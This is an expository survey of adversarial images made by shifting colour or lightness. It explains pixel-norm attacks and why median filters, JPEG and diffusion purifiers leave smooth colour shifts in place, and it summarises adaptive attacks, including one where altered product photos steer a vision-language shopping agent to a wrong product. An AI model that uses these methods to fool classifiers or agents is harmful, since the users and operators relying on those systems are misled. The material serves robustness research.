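# Adversarial images made by changing colour or lightness, and why denoising does not stop them

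## Adversarial examples and the limits of pixel norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still sees the original content. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, using photographs with a faint added pattern. From about 2018, other researchers began making adversarial images by shifting a photograph's colours or lightness, often by large amounts, with the sole condition that the result still pass for an ordinary photograph. Part of the appeal was the claim that cleaning an image before classification may remove a faint pattern but leaves a colour shift largely in place. To assess that claim, readers need to know how the older attacks work, how researchers measured the size of a change, and why many of them became dissatisfied with that measure.

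### What a classifier computes and how an attack works

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the numbers making up an image and returns a score for each class it has learned. A colour image of 224×224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. Each is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the raw scores, or logits, are $Z(x)_i$, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

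$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits when it converts them to probabilities, so this is also the class with the highest logit. An untargeted attack therefore succeeds when it makes the logit of any wrong class higher than that of the correct class. A targeted attack must give the highest logit to a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

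The classic attacks add a pattern $\delta$ to the image $x$ and keep its size small. Researchers usually measure that size with an Lp norm, most often one of these two:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, regardless of how many other values change.

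Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a maximisation. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ within a bound $\varepsilon$ that makes the model's loss $L$ as high as possible, the loss being a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label $y$. Projected gradient descent, the standard method for this search, repeats one step:

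$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. The attack moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses were all close together, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

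Mądry and colleagues' formulation also helps explain why norms became popular. A norm bound defines an exact set of permitted images, and if the loss stays low over the whole set, no permitted attack can succeed. Adversarial training aims to achieve this by training a model on adversarial examples so that it classifies them correctly. However, Mądry and colleagues chose this set for convenience and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

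Carlini and Wagner fixed no bound in advance. Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the distance together with a penalty for failure:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

Here $t$ is the target class. The penalty is positive while any other class scores higher than the target, and reaches zero when the target ties with the highest-scoring other class. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the search continue until the target's score is higher by $\kappa$. For an untargeted attack on an image with true label $y$, the attacker minimises $\max(Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i,\ -\kappa)$.

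Using the margin between logits as the penalty made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible penalties and found that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Near the original image, small changes hardly affect the probability of the target class, so the search makes no progress unless the constant $c$ is very large. Once the search does progress, such a large $c$ makes the penalty outweigh the distance term. Logits avoid this problem because they change roughly linearly as the image changes. Several colour attacks later adopted this margin loss, but searched over the settings of a colour change instead of a free pattern $\delta$.

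### Where the norms misjudge a change

Suppose someone adds 20 levels to every value in a 224×224 colour photograph without any value exceeding the maximum of 255. The L-infinity distance is 20/255, or 0.078. The L2 distance is 0.078 multiplied by the square root of 150,528, the number of values, or about 30. *R-LPIPS* (2023) used an L-infinity bound of 0.05 for attacks on ImageNet-100, a subset of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Changing every value in the same photograph by 0.05 would give an L2 distance of only about 19. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. At that network's input size of 299×299, such a change has an L2 distance of at most about 2. By these standards the brightened photograph is far from the original, yet it shows the same scene, as if the camera had used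 a slightly longer exposure.

Now suppose that each value goes up or down by 20 at random. Clipping aside, both norms stay the same, but coarse coloured grain covers the picture. The norms add up the changes, or pick out the largest, and do not depend on where the changes fall or whether neighbouring pixels change together.

Much weaker patterns than this are visible too. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants increase the strength of a change until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and kept results from the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. On the macaw, participants noticed a projected-gradient-descent pattern at a median L2 distance of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, but noticed a shift of the whole image only at about 4,402.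 Spread evenly over all the values, these distances are roughly 2 levels per value for the pattern and 8.5 for the shift.

In the same study, participants noticed the whole-image shift of the panda at a median of 9.5 levels, so most people would probably notice a 20-level brightening with the original beside it. The match is not exact, because the shift in the experiment moved dark values up and light values down, towards mid-grey. The brightening therefore shouldn't be called invisible, but a person who has never seen the original would have little reason to suspect the brighter copy.

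Choosing a different Lp norm would not solve the problem. On the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median strength of 62 levels, and a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. At equal strength, these two changes have the same Lp norm for every p, so none of these norms can explain the difference. On the panda, people noticed a change to a central square at a lower strength than the same change to the whole image, although the whole-image change alters almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change visible. The 3-norm came closest to the human data but still varied a good deal. Three photographs are a small sample, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject a measure that is supposed to hold for every image.

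In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had already shown with small thumbnails that people may put two images in different categories even when both are the same norm distance from the original. A slight rotation is perhaps the plainest case of a norm failing to match perception. As *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, the change is almost invisible but produces a large distance, because nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value.

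### The case for dropping the bound

The best-supported reason researchers give for abandoning pixel norms is that they agree poorly with human perception. Another reason, which needs no experiment, is that a real attacker does not have to stay within a bound, as *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) points out. Whether a defence built for bounded noise also works against other changes has to be tested, and the early evidence was discouraging. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites work in which models hardened against L-infinity noise still failed on small rotations and shifts.

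The remaining reasons are practical, and *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a paper on attacks through lightness, gives all of them. Denoising can remove small perturbations; many attacks produce fractional pixel values and lose their effect when the image is saved with integer values; and faint noise is difficult to reproduce on a physical object with patches or paint. These are claims about how attacks perform, and they are not equally well supported.

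Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) note in *ColorFool* that norm-bounded perturbations often have high spatial frequencies, meaning that they vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Smoothing filters reduce this variation, so denoising could plausibly weaken these perturbations. The amount of protection has to be measured, because it depends on the filter and on whether the attacker designed the attack to survive it.

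Rounding is the weakest of the three. Carlini and Wagner, whose perturbations were among the smallest of their time, found that rounding slightly degraded their attacks, but that a simple search changing one pixel value at a time restored the quality in every case. All the success rates they report are for images already rounded to integers. Rounding has even less effect with the larger bounds common elsewhere, because it moves a value by at most half a level.

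The evidence on physical reproduction was mixed from the start. Carlini and Wagner mention earlier work in which adversarial images still succeeded after being photographed, so faint patterns can survive a camera. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) suggests that large, uniform changes "may" be easier to reproduce in the physical world than small ones, which environmental noise could obscure. This conjecture needs tests with real objects and cameras.

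Work on bounded attacks has continued despite this. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is about attacks under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values.

### Attacks without a bound

*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image $x'$ that the model misclassifies, subject to the condition that "$x'$ is natural". A computer can check whether the model misclassifies the image, but there is no agreed test for whether the image is natural, and researchers have used different criteria instead.

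Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, with no original to stay close to. Models had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed one of the two and the model confidently gave the other. This rule preserves the meaning of the image but does not restrict its appearance, so a bird under a green sky would be allowed. For Huang and colleagues, an attack has to avoid a green sky because it would alert a human guard. A stricter test has people pick the real photograph out of a pair. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), participants saw each pair for three seconds and chose the recoloured image as the real one 47.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean they could not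 tell the two apart. Automatic similarity scores are cheaper than human judges but cannot replace them, because changes too small to see can overturn the scores, a weakness examined in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023).

Adversarial images can also be made without changing colour or lightness. Geometric attacks rotate, shift or warp the image. Semantic attacks, as Huang and colleagues call them, add an object or a texture, such as a printed spectacle frame that causes a face-recognition system to err. In their view, both kinds tend to be noticeable because they leave black borders after a rotation, bend the edges of desks, or add objects that do not belong in the scene. A colour change preserves every outline, though it can turn a river purple. A lightness change also preserves the hues, and people are used to seeing the same scene under different light. This comparison is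 part of Huang and colleagues' argument for their own method, and it does not establish how natural that method's images look.

### Colour spaces

The form of a colour attack depends on how it encodes colour. Most classifiers take red, green and blue (RGB) values. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that distances between RGB colours correspond only weakly to the differences people see, and that no single RGB channel holds brightness. The HSV space separates hue, saturation and value, so an attacker can shift the hue of a whole image without changing its value. But value is just the largest of the three RGB numbers, so pure yellow and pure blue have the same value even though yellow looks far lighter.

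Lab follows human vision more closely than RGB. Its L channel runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, its a channel from green to red, and its b channel from blue to yellow. An attack can therefore change a and b while keeping lightness fixed, or do the reverse. LUV, short for CIELUV, also has a lightness channel and two colour channels, U and V. It spaces colours so that the straight-line distance between two of them roughly matches the difference people perceive. Laidlaw and Feizi ran their recolouring attack on one photograph in both RGB and CIELUV. The RGB version had bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked more realistic. They also tried HSV, which, like RGB, is not perceptually accurate. The conversion from RGB to HSV is also hard to differentiate, which hinders gradient-based attacks.

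### Access, transfer and success rates

Projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the target model's gradients, either by sending it images and reading its answers or by building the image on a substitute model and hoping it also works on the target. Researchers call success on a second model "transfer", and it matters in practice because companies seldom publish the models they deploy.

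The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of altered images that the model gets wrong, but researchers do not all count it the same way. Shamsabadi and colleagues count an image as a success when the model's answer differs from the one it gave for the clean version, so an unaltered photograph scores zero by definition. Yuan and colleagues also report a "success rate" for unaltered photographs, which is the models' ordinary error rate. It ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 percent across the nine models they tested and was highest for Inception v3. A transfer rate of 25 percent on Inception v3, counted this way, would be only modestly higher than the rate with no attack.

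## What denoisers remove and what they leave

A denoiser is any step that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. The oldest ones average neighbouring pixels, take their median, round pixel values to fewer levels, or compress the image as a JPEG. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested their colour attack against rounding to between 1 and 7 bits, median windows 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide, and JPEG at quality settings of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Newer defences clean the image with a neural network, often a diffusion model.

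Much of what these steps do to a given change can be worked out with arithmetic. This section follows two kinds of change through each step. The first is fine noise, either a checkerboard that raises one pixel and lowers the next by the same amount, or a pattern of equal-sized changes with random signs. The second is a smooth change, such as the 20-level brightening in the previous section.

### Averaging

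A 3×3 mean filter replaces each value with the average of the nine values in the square around it. If a checkerboard pattern adds $c$ to half the pixels of a flat grey patch and subtracts $c$ from the rest, the square around a raised pixel holds five raised pixels and four lowered ones. Their changes add up to $c$, so the filter reduces the centre pixel's change from $c$ to $c/9$. If each pixel's sign is instead chosen independently at random, the sum of the nine changes has a standard deviation of $3c$, and their average has a standard deviation of $c/3$. Brightening the patch by 20 raises all nine values by 20, so their average also rises by 20.

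These are three cases of one rule. A filter with weights $w_{m,n}$ multiplies a wave of frequency $(\omega_1,\omega_2)$ by

$$H(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\sum_{m,n} w_{m,n}\,e^{-i(\omega_1 m+\omega_2 n)}$$

Frequency here runs from 0, for a uniform change, to $\pi$, for one that flips at every pixel. For the 3×3 mean the sum works out as

$$H(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\frac{(1+2\cos\omega_1)(1+2\cos\omega_2)}{9}$$

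$H$ is 1/9 at $(\pi,\pi)$, the checkerboard, and 1 at $(0,0)$. A broad shading that completes one cycle across a 224-pixel image keeps 99.97 percent of its strength. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, and the average of $|H|^2$ over them is 1/9, so the noise's variance falls to a ninth and its standard deviation to a third.

The value of $H$ at frequency zero is the sum of the filter's weights. Every smoothing filter has weights that sum to 1, because otherwise it would brighten or darken every image, so no such filter can remove a uniform shift, however wide its window. A wider window suppresses more noise but also blurs more of the photograph, because $H$ acts on the photograph's fine detail in the same way as it acts on noise.

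Real recolourings are rarely uniform. If an attacker turns a grey wall blue but leaves the red chair in front of it alone, the change stops abruptly at the edge of the chair and so contains high frequencies. Averaging blurs this boundary, but it also blurs the edge that the photograph already has there. If the attacker replaces each value $v$ with $av+b$, the average of the new values is exactly $a$ times the old average plus $b$, so filtering before or after the change gives the same picture. A nonlinear function breaks this equality only in averaging windows that contain different values, which occur along edges and in texture.

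### Median filtering

A median filter sorts the values in its window and keeps the middle one, which works well against scattered errors. If five of the nine values in a 3×3 window agree, the output is that value, however wrong the other four are.

A median filter leaves a checkerboard on a flat patch unchanged. The 3×3 window around a raised pixel holds five raised values and four lowered ones, so the median is a raised value. A 5×5 window gives the same result, with thirteen against twelve. Random-sign noise on a flat patch becomes coarser but no weaker, because each output pixel takes the sign of the majority in its window. With Gaussian noise, the median of nine values has about 0.41 of the original standard deviation, compared with 0.33 for the mean. The type of noise matters somewhat in practice, because projected gradient descent tends to push many values to one limit or the other.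 However, few photographs are flat. In textured areas the photograph's own variation largely determines which value is the median, so the filter's effect on a real perturbation depends on the image.

For lightness changes there is an exact result. Let $\varphi$ be a lightness curve that never falls, so that a lighter pixel never becomes darker than one that was darker before. Sort the nine values in a window:

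$$v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots\le v_{(9)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \varphi(v_{(1)})\le \varphi(v_{(2)})\le\dots\le\varphi(v_{(9)})$$

The curve moves the values but keeps their order, so the fifth value is still the fifth, and

$$\mathrm{med}\big(\varphi(v_1),\dots,\varphi(v_9)\big)=\varphi\big(\mathrm{med}(v_1,\dots,v_9)\big)$$

Filtering the altered photograph therefore gives exactly the same picture as filtering the original and then applying the curve, so the filter removes none of the change. This still holds when the image is saved with integer values, because rounding also keeps the pixel values in order.

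The proof fails for a curve that rises in one place and falls in another, since such a curve can reorder the values. For example, if a curve sends the values 10, 20 and 30 in a window to 50, 10 and 40, the old median, 20, becomes 10, but the median of the new values is 40. Flat areas still keep their change, because all the values in the window move together. The result also holds only for the channel in which the filter works. A median filter that treats red, green and blue separately commutes with an increasing curve on each channel, but not exactly with a colour map in which, say, the new red depends on the old green.

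### Fewer levels and JPEG

Reducing an image to 3 bits per channel leaves eight levels in each channel, about 36 apart. Values of 118, 120 and 122 all become 109, so noise of ±2 around 120 disappears. Around 127, close to the boundary between two levels, the same noise sends some pixels to 109 and others to 146, which turns a faint pattern into a strong one. On a flat patch, the effect on a brightening of 20 also depends on the starting value. A change from 95 to 115 disappears because both values become 109, while a change from 120 to 140 grows to about 36 because the values become 109 and 146. Over a photograph with a wide spread of values, these errors roughly cancel. A shift of 20 moves about 55 percent of the values up one level, so the average brightening is still about 20.

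JPEG rounds too, but it rounds frequencies. It separates brightness from colour, cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128, and expresses each block as a sum of cosine waves. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the transform, which for a row of eight values is

$$g_k=\lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{7}v_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{16},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{\tfrac18},\quad \lambda_k=\tfrac12\ \text{for } k\ge 1$$

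JPEG applies this transform to the rows and then to the columns, which gives 64 coefficients per block. It divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies it by the step size when someone opens the file. The step sizes are larger for finer waves, to which the eye is less sensitive.

The coefficient for $k=0$ in both directions is the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, or eight times their average. Brightening a block by 20 levels raises this coefficient by 160. At quality 50 the standard brightness table has a step of 16 for this coefficient, so the shift is exactly ten steps and rounding leaves it at 20 levels. A shift of 21 levels would be ten and a half steps, and rounding would change it to 20 or 22 levels. The other 63 coefficients do not change, because each of their waves sums to zero over the block.

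Each row of the checkerboard alternates $+1,-1,+1,\dots$ and has nonzero coefficients only at odd $k$, equal to $1/(2\cos(k\pi/16))$. The largest is 2.56, at $k=7$. The largest coefficient of a checkerboard of ±2 levels is therefore $2\times2.56^2$, or 13.1, and its step in the table is 99. The next largest are 4.6, with steps of 92 and 100. On a flat block, all the checkerboard's coefficients round to zero and the pattern disappears.

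On a textured block the outcome depends on the photograph. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, state the condition for a single coefficient. If the clean coefficient lies a distance $|r|$ from the nearest multiple of the step $Q$, a change $d$ leaves no trace when

$$|d|<\frac{Q}{2}-|r|$$

If a coefficient is close to a rounding boundary, a small change can move it across, and the file then stores a change of a full step. A strong perturbation can also survive rounding. A checkerboard of ±8 levels, which just fits within the common bound of 8/255, has a largest coefficient of 52.5. This is more than half the rounding step of 99, so JPEG rounds it up to 99 and returns that wave almost twice as strong. Rounding seems to explain only part of the protection, because when Lin and colleagues compared the share of coefficients that met the condition with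 the accuracy they measured behind JPEG, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.26 on their two tasks.

A colour shift passes through JPEG much as a brightening does. The standard quantisation table for the two colour channels starts with a step of 17. Many files also store colour at half resolution, which averages away fine colour noise but leaves a broad tint in place.

### Learned denoisers and diffusion purification

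A learned denoiser is a network trained on pairs of spoiled and clean images to undo the kinds of damage those pairs contain. If the only damage is fine noise, the two images in each pair have the same overall colour, so the training penalises any change to the overall colour.

Diffusion purification needs no examples of attacks. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise little by little. DiffPure, the method introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses such a model in two stages: it adds noise to the incoming image, enough to cover an adversarial pattern, and then has the model remove the noise. For a clean image $x$ with a perturbation $\delta$, the equation in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) for the first stage amounts to

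$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Each value in the image gets its own independent random number $z$. The constant $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ increases, so a larger $t^*$ adds more noise.

For example, at $\bar\alpha=0.8$, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 57 levels, while the 20-level brightening shrinks to 18. The noise hides this shift in any single pixel. But averaged over the 50,176 values of one channel, the noise has a standard deviation of only a quarter of a level, and the shift is 70 times larger than that. Even averaged over an 8×8 patch, the shift is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise.

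This alone does not separate a colour shift from fine noise. The same calculation works for any known pattern, and a 20-level checkerboard would stand out just as clearly to someone who knew to look for it. The difference comes from what photographs are like. Photographs vary a great deal in overall brightness and colour and have little strength at the very finest frequencies. Suppose photographs vary with variance $S(f)$ at frequency $f$. The linear denoiser with the smallest average error then keeps this share of whatever it finds there:

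$$G(f)=\frac{\bar\alpha\,S(f)}{\bar\alpha\,S(f)+1-\bar\alpha}$$

If, for illustration, the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 30 levels and a coefficient at the finest frequency has a standard deviation of 1 level, the denoiser keeps 99.99 percent of the brightening and less than 0.03 percent of the checkerboard. Unlike this denoiser, a diffusion model is not linear, but it is trained on the same kind of photographs and has the same trade-off.

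A diffusion model can also use knowledge that a linear filter lacks, such as the usual colour of a banana. In principle it draws its output from the images that could have produced the noisy one:

$$p(x\mid x_{t^*})\ \propto\ p(x)\;p(x_{t^*}\mid x)$$

The first factor is how common an image is, and the second is how well it fits the noisy input. If an attacker turns a red car blue, the first factor favours red little, if at all, because blue cars are common too, and the second favours blue. For the uniform brightening above, the original would have to be about $e^{2470}$ times as probable as the brightened version to outweigh the evidence in the noisy image. The first factor favours correcting an odd colour, such as a green sky, more strongly, but at moderate noise the input is still strong evidence for green. Trained models only approximate this formula, so their colours may drift. Even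 when the attacker's change survives denoising, the classifier may no longer err, so its accuracy has to be measured.

Lin and colleagues tested this indirectly with SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise to add to each image. For photographs with a visible, slowly varying perturbation, the estimate was only about 1 percent higher than for clean photographs. They concluded that the estimator treats such a perturbation as clean content.

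### Why more noise is no remedy

A defender could add enough noise to hide the brightening as well, but the object that the classifier is supposed to name would disappear first. For the brightening to be no larger than the noise after averaging over the whole channel, $\bar\alpha$ would have to fall to about 0.0008. By the same calculation, an object 30 pixels square that differs from its background by 100 levels would then be weaker than the noise.

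Purifiers therefore run at much lower settings. According to *LightPure* (2024), they can use fewer noise steps than image generation because adversarial perturbations are "typically small". *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the choice as a trade-off between removing the perturbation and keeping the image's meaning, and *NADD* (2026) reports that too much noise removes an image's global content and raises the error rate. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) also found that a moderate amount of diffusion worked best, since longer diffusion lowered accuracy on clean images and shorter diffusion made attacks easier.

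Lin and colleagues measured the balance on a more recent kind of system, an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. The agent had to choose a named product from five on a shop page. An attacker who did not know about the defence altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64 levels per value to make the agent choose it. The noise level is the fraction of the full diffusion process that the purifier ran.

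| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy on attacked pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

Above 0.3, the purifier reduced accuracy further on clean pages and did not improve it on attacked ones. With 60 attacked pages, the small differences among the last three accuracies on them may be due to chance, but the growing loss on clean pages is clear.

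### The assumption of an added pattern

*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally what purifiers miss. It argues that existing purifiers implicitly assume the attacker added a pattern to the image. Any change can be described this way, with $\delta$ as the difference between the original and changed images. But a blur or distortion may produce a $\delta$ with a large L2 norm, and a search that allows for a $\delta$ that large will find plausible clean images from several classes. The purifier may then choose an image from the wrong class.

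They support this with a derivation. Suppose a purifier looks for the clean image $x$ and the added pattern $\delta$ that together best explain the input $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$:

$$\max_{x}\max_{\delta}\ \log p(x)+\log p(\delta)-\lambda\,\|x_{\mathrm{adv}}-x-\delta\|_2^2$$

If every $\delta$ is equally probable and none is too large, the best choice for any $x$ is $\delta=x_{\mathrm{adv}}-x$. The last term becomes zero and the second is a constant, so only $\max_x \log p(x)$ remains. This is the objective of one existing purifier, which starts from the input and moves it towards images to which a diffusion model assigns higher probability. The claim is proved for that method, but Nan and colleagues argue only by extension for DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it.

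The reduced objective no longer contains the input, which is used only as the starting point for the search. A recoloured photograph that looks ordinary starts in a region of high probability, so the search is unlikely to move it far, and nothing in the objective directs it towards the original colours in particular.

A uniform brightening is literally an added pattern, but purifiers can do little to remove it. Whether a purifier can remove a colour or lightness change depends more on the change's size and smoothness than on whether an attacker made it by addition. Nan and colleagues tested blur, covering patches and geometric distortion, and existing purifiers did worse on most of these than on added noise. They did not test colour or lightness changes, so their experiments are evidence about those changes only by analogy.

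### Are bounded perturbations really fine noise?

The arithmetic so far explains why smooth changes survive denoising. The claim that denoising stops the classic attacks depends on their perturbations being mainly high-frequency, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether they are.

Some evidence supports the claim. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites work that attributes adversarial examples to high frequencies, which classifiers can use but people barely see. It also cites a finding that universal perturbations, single patterns that disrupt a classifier on many images, consist mainly of high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) contrasts such results with successful low-frequency attacks and calls the literature contradictory.

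Maiya and colleagues trace much of the contradiction to the choice of images. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a classifier's output, averaged over whole validation sets. These were high frequencies on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny ImageNet. They also trained classifiers with 90 percent of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed from the images. Accuracy fell by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10, 10 percent on Tiny ImageNet and 35 percent on ImageNet. They suggest that early successes with blurring and JPEG, mostly on CIFAR-10, led people to conclude that the perturbations must be high-frequency. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) broadly agrees, though it found CIFAR-10 classifiers sensitive to low frequencies as well as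 high ones. Most colour attacks target ImageNet-sized photographs, for which the assumption that perturbations are high-frequency is weakest.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested low-frequency perturbations against the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which cleaned or transformed an image before passing it to adversarially trained classifiers. The winner used a learned denoiser and the fourth-placed entry used median smoothing. On 1,000 images, bounded perturbations confined to low frequencies succeeded far more often than ordinary ones. They succeeded exactly as often against the learned denoiser as against the same classifier without it. Perturbations confined to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies did worse, so the advantage came from the low frequencies and not from having fewer components to search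 over.

Sharma and colleagues found no advantage on CIFAR-10 or when they transferred perturbations between ordinary, undefended classifiers. The low-frequency patterns were also visible at the competition's bound of 16/255. "Low" is a relative term, and in one of their main settings the waves could repeat as often as every five pixels, which puts them between a checkerboard and a uniform tint in scale. A 3×3 mean would roughly halve the strength of the finest waves.

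*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports a similar result for two simpler defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and rounding to 3 bits. Against a defended classifier, a black-box attack consistently failed to find an imperceptible perturbation, but the low-frequency version of the same attack usually found one.

More recent evidence shows that denoising can stop low-frequency attacks, even when most of the pattern remains. On the shop pages of Lin and colleagues, low-frequency perturbations fooled the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages. The same perturbations worked on only 2 after the researchers halved the resolution of the altered photographs, compressed them as JPEGs at quality 75 and enlarged them again. In another test, a median of 91 percent of the energy of such perturbations remained in the product photograph after the main diffusion purifier, yet the agent still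 chose correctly on 87.5 percent of the attacked pages. The attack presumably depended on details that the purifier removed. These attacks had to make the agent choose one particular wrong product, which is harder than causing any error at all. Even so, the results give reason not to infer an attack's success from its frequency alone, and this applies to colour attacks as well.

### Attackers who know about the denoiser

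Most of the results above come from attackers who took no account of the denoiser. Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence, and simple denoisers do very badly against them, even when the attacker stays within a small pixel-norm bound.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, placed JPEG compression in front of a standard ImageNet classifier. The classifier labelled 70.3 percent of the images correctly without an attack, and 60.8 percent with a bound of 8/255 and an attacker who did not know about the compression. Under the most effective adaptive attack, accuracy fell to 0.24 percent.

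One neural network trained to compress images appeared almost immune at first. Accuracy stayed at 78.7 percent when the attacker used gradients computed through the compressor, but fell to 0.02 percent with gradients from a stand-in network that imitated it. The compressor had made the gradients useless without making the classifier any more robust, an effect known as gradient masking. Compressors that fill in realistic detail held up better. With one of them, accuracy was 21.2 percent under the best short adaptive attack at the same bound, but dropped to 6.5 percent when the attack ran for 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images.

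Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack, partly because an attacker has to follow gradients back through hundreds of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes each gradient unreliable. Kang and colleagues found ways around these problems. On CIFAR-10, at a bound of 8/255, they reduced the accuracy of purified classifiers by over 20 percent more than earlier attacks had, and on ImageNet, at 4/255, by over 10 percent more. In a small test of a later diffusion defence, Räber and colleagues lowered accuracy to about 20 percent at 8/255.

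Lin and colleagues report the most recent comparison, again using 60 shop pages and their looser bound of 64/255. The figures are the percentage of attacked pages on which the agent chose correctly.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added random noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same purifier with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |

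The diffusion purifier kept far more of its protection than JPEG did, but its accuracy figures under adaptive attack are upper limits, because a longer or better attack could lower them. When the researchers made the attack three times as long and added a restart, on 20 of the pages, accuracy with a simpler diffusion purifier fell from 95 to 80 percent. With the purifier in the table, it fell only from 97.5 to 95 percent.

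An adaptive attacker who knows that a site compresses its images can design a bounded perturbation to survive the compression. A broad colour shift survives without this preparation, which is an advantage when the attacker does not know the defence. An experiment that runs both kinds of image through a denoiser, without letting either attacker prepare for it, measures only this advantage, so it cannot show that bounded perturbations are inherently easier to remove.

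## Recolouring a whole image by one rule

A colour map assigns each colour a new one, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way, whatever they show. The attacker searches for a map that makes the classifier err, instead of choosing a separate change for each pixel. The simplest attack of this kind uses a map defined by two numbers, and a later one uses a map defined by about 49,000.

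### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced what Yuan and colleagues regard as the first such attack. They started from a finding in psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour, so a blue horse is still a horse. Their attack converts the image to HSV, adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value channel alone:

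$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V$$

Hue is a position on a colour wheel that starts and ends at red, so a sum above 1 wraps round. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour, and the clip keeps it in that range.

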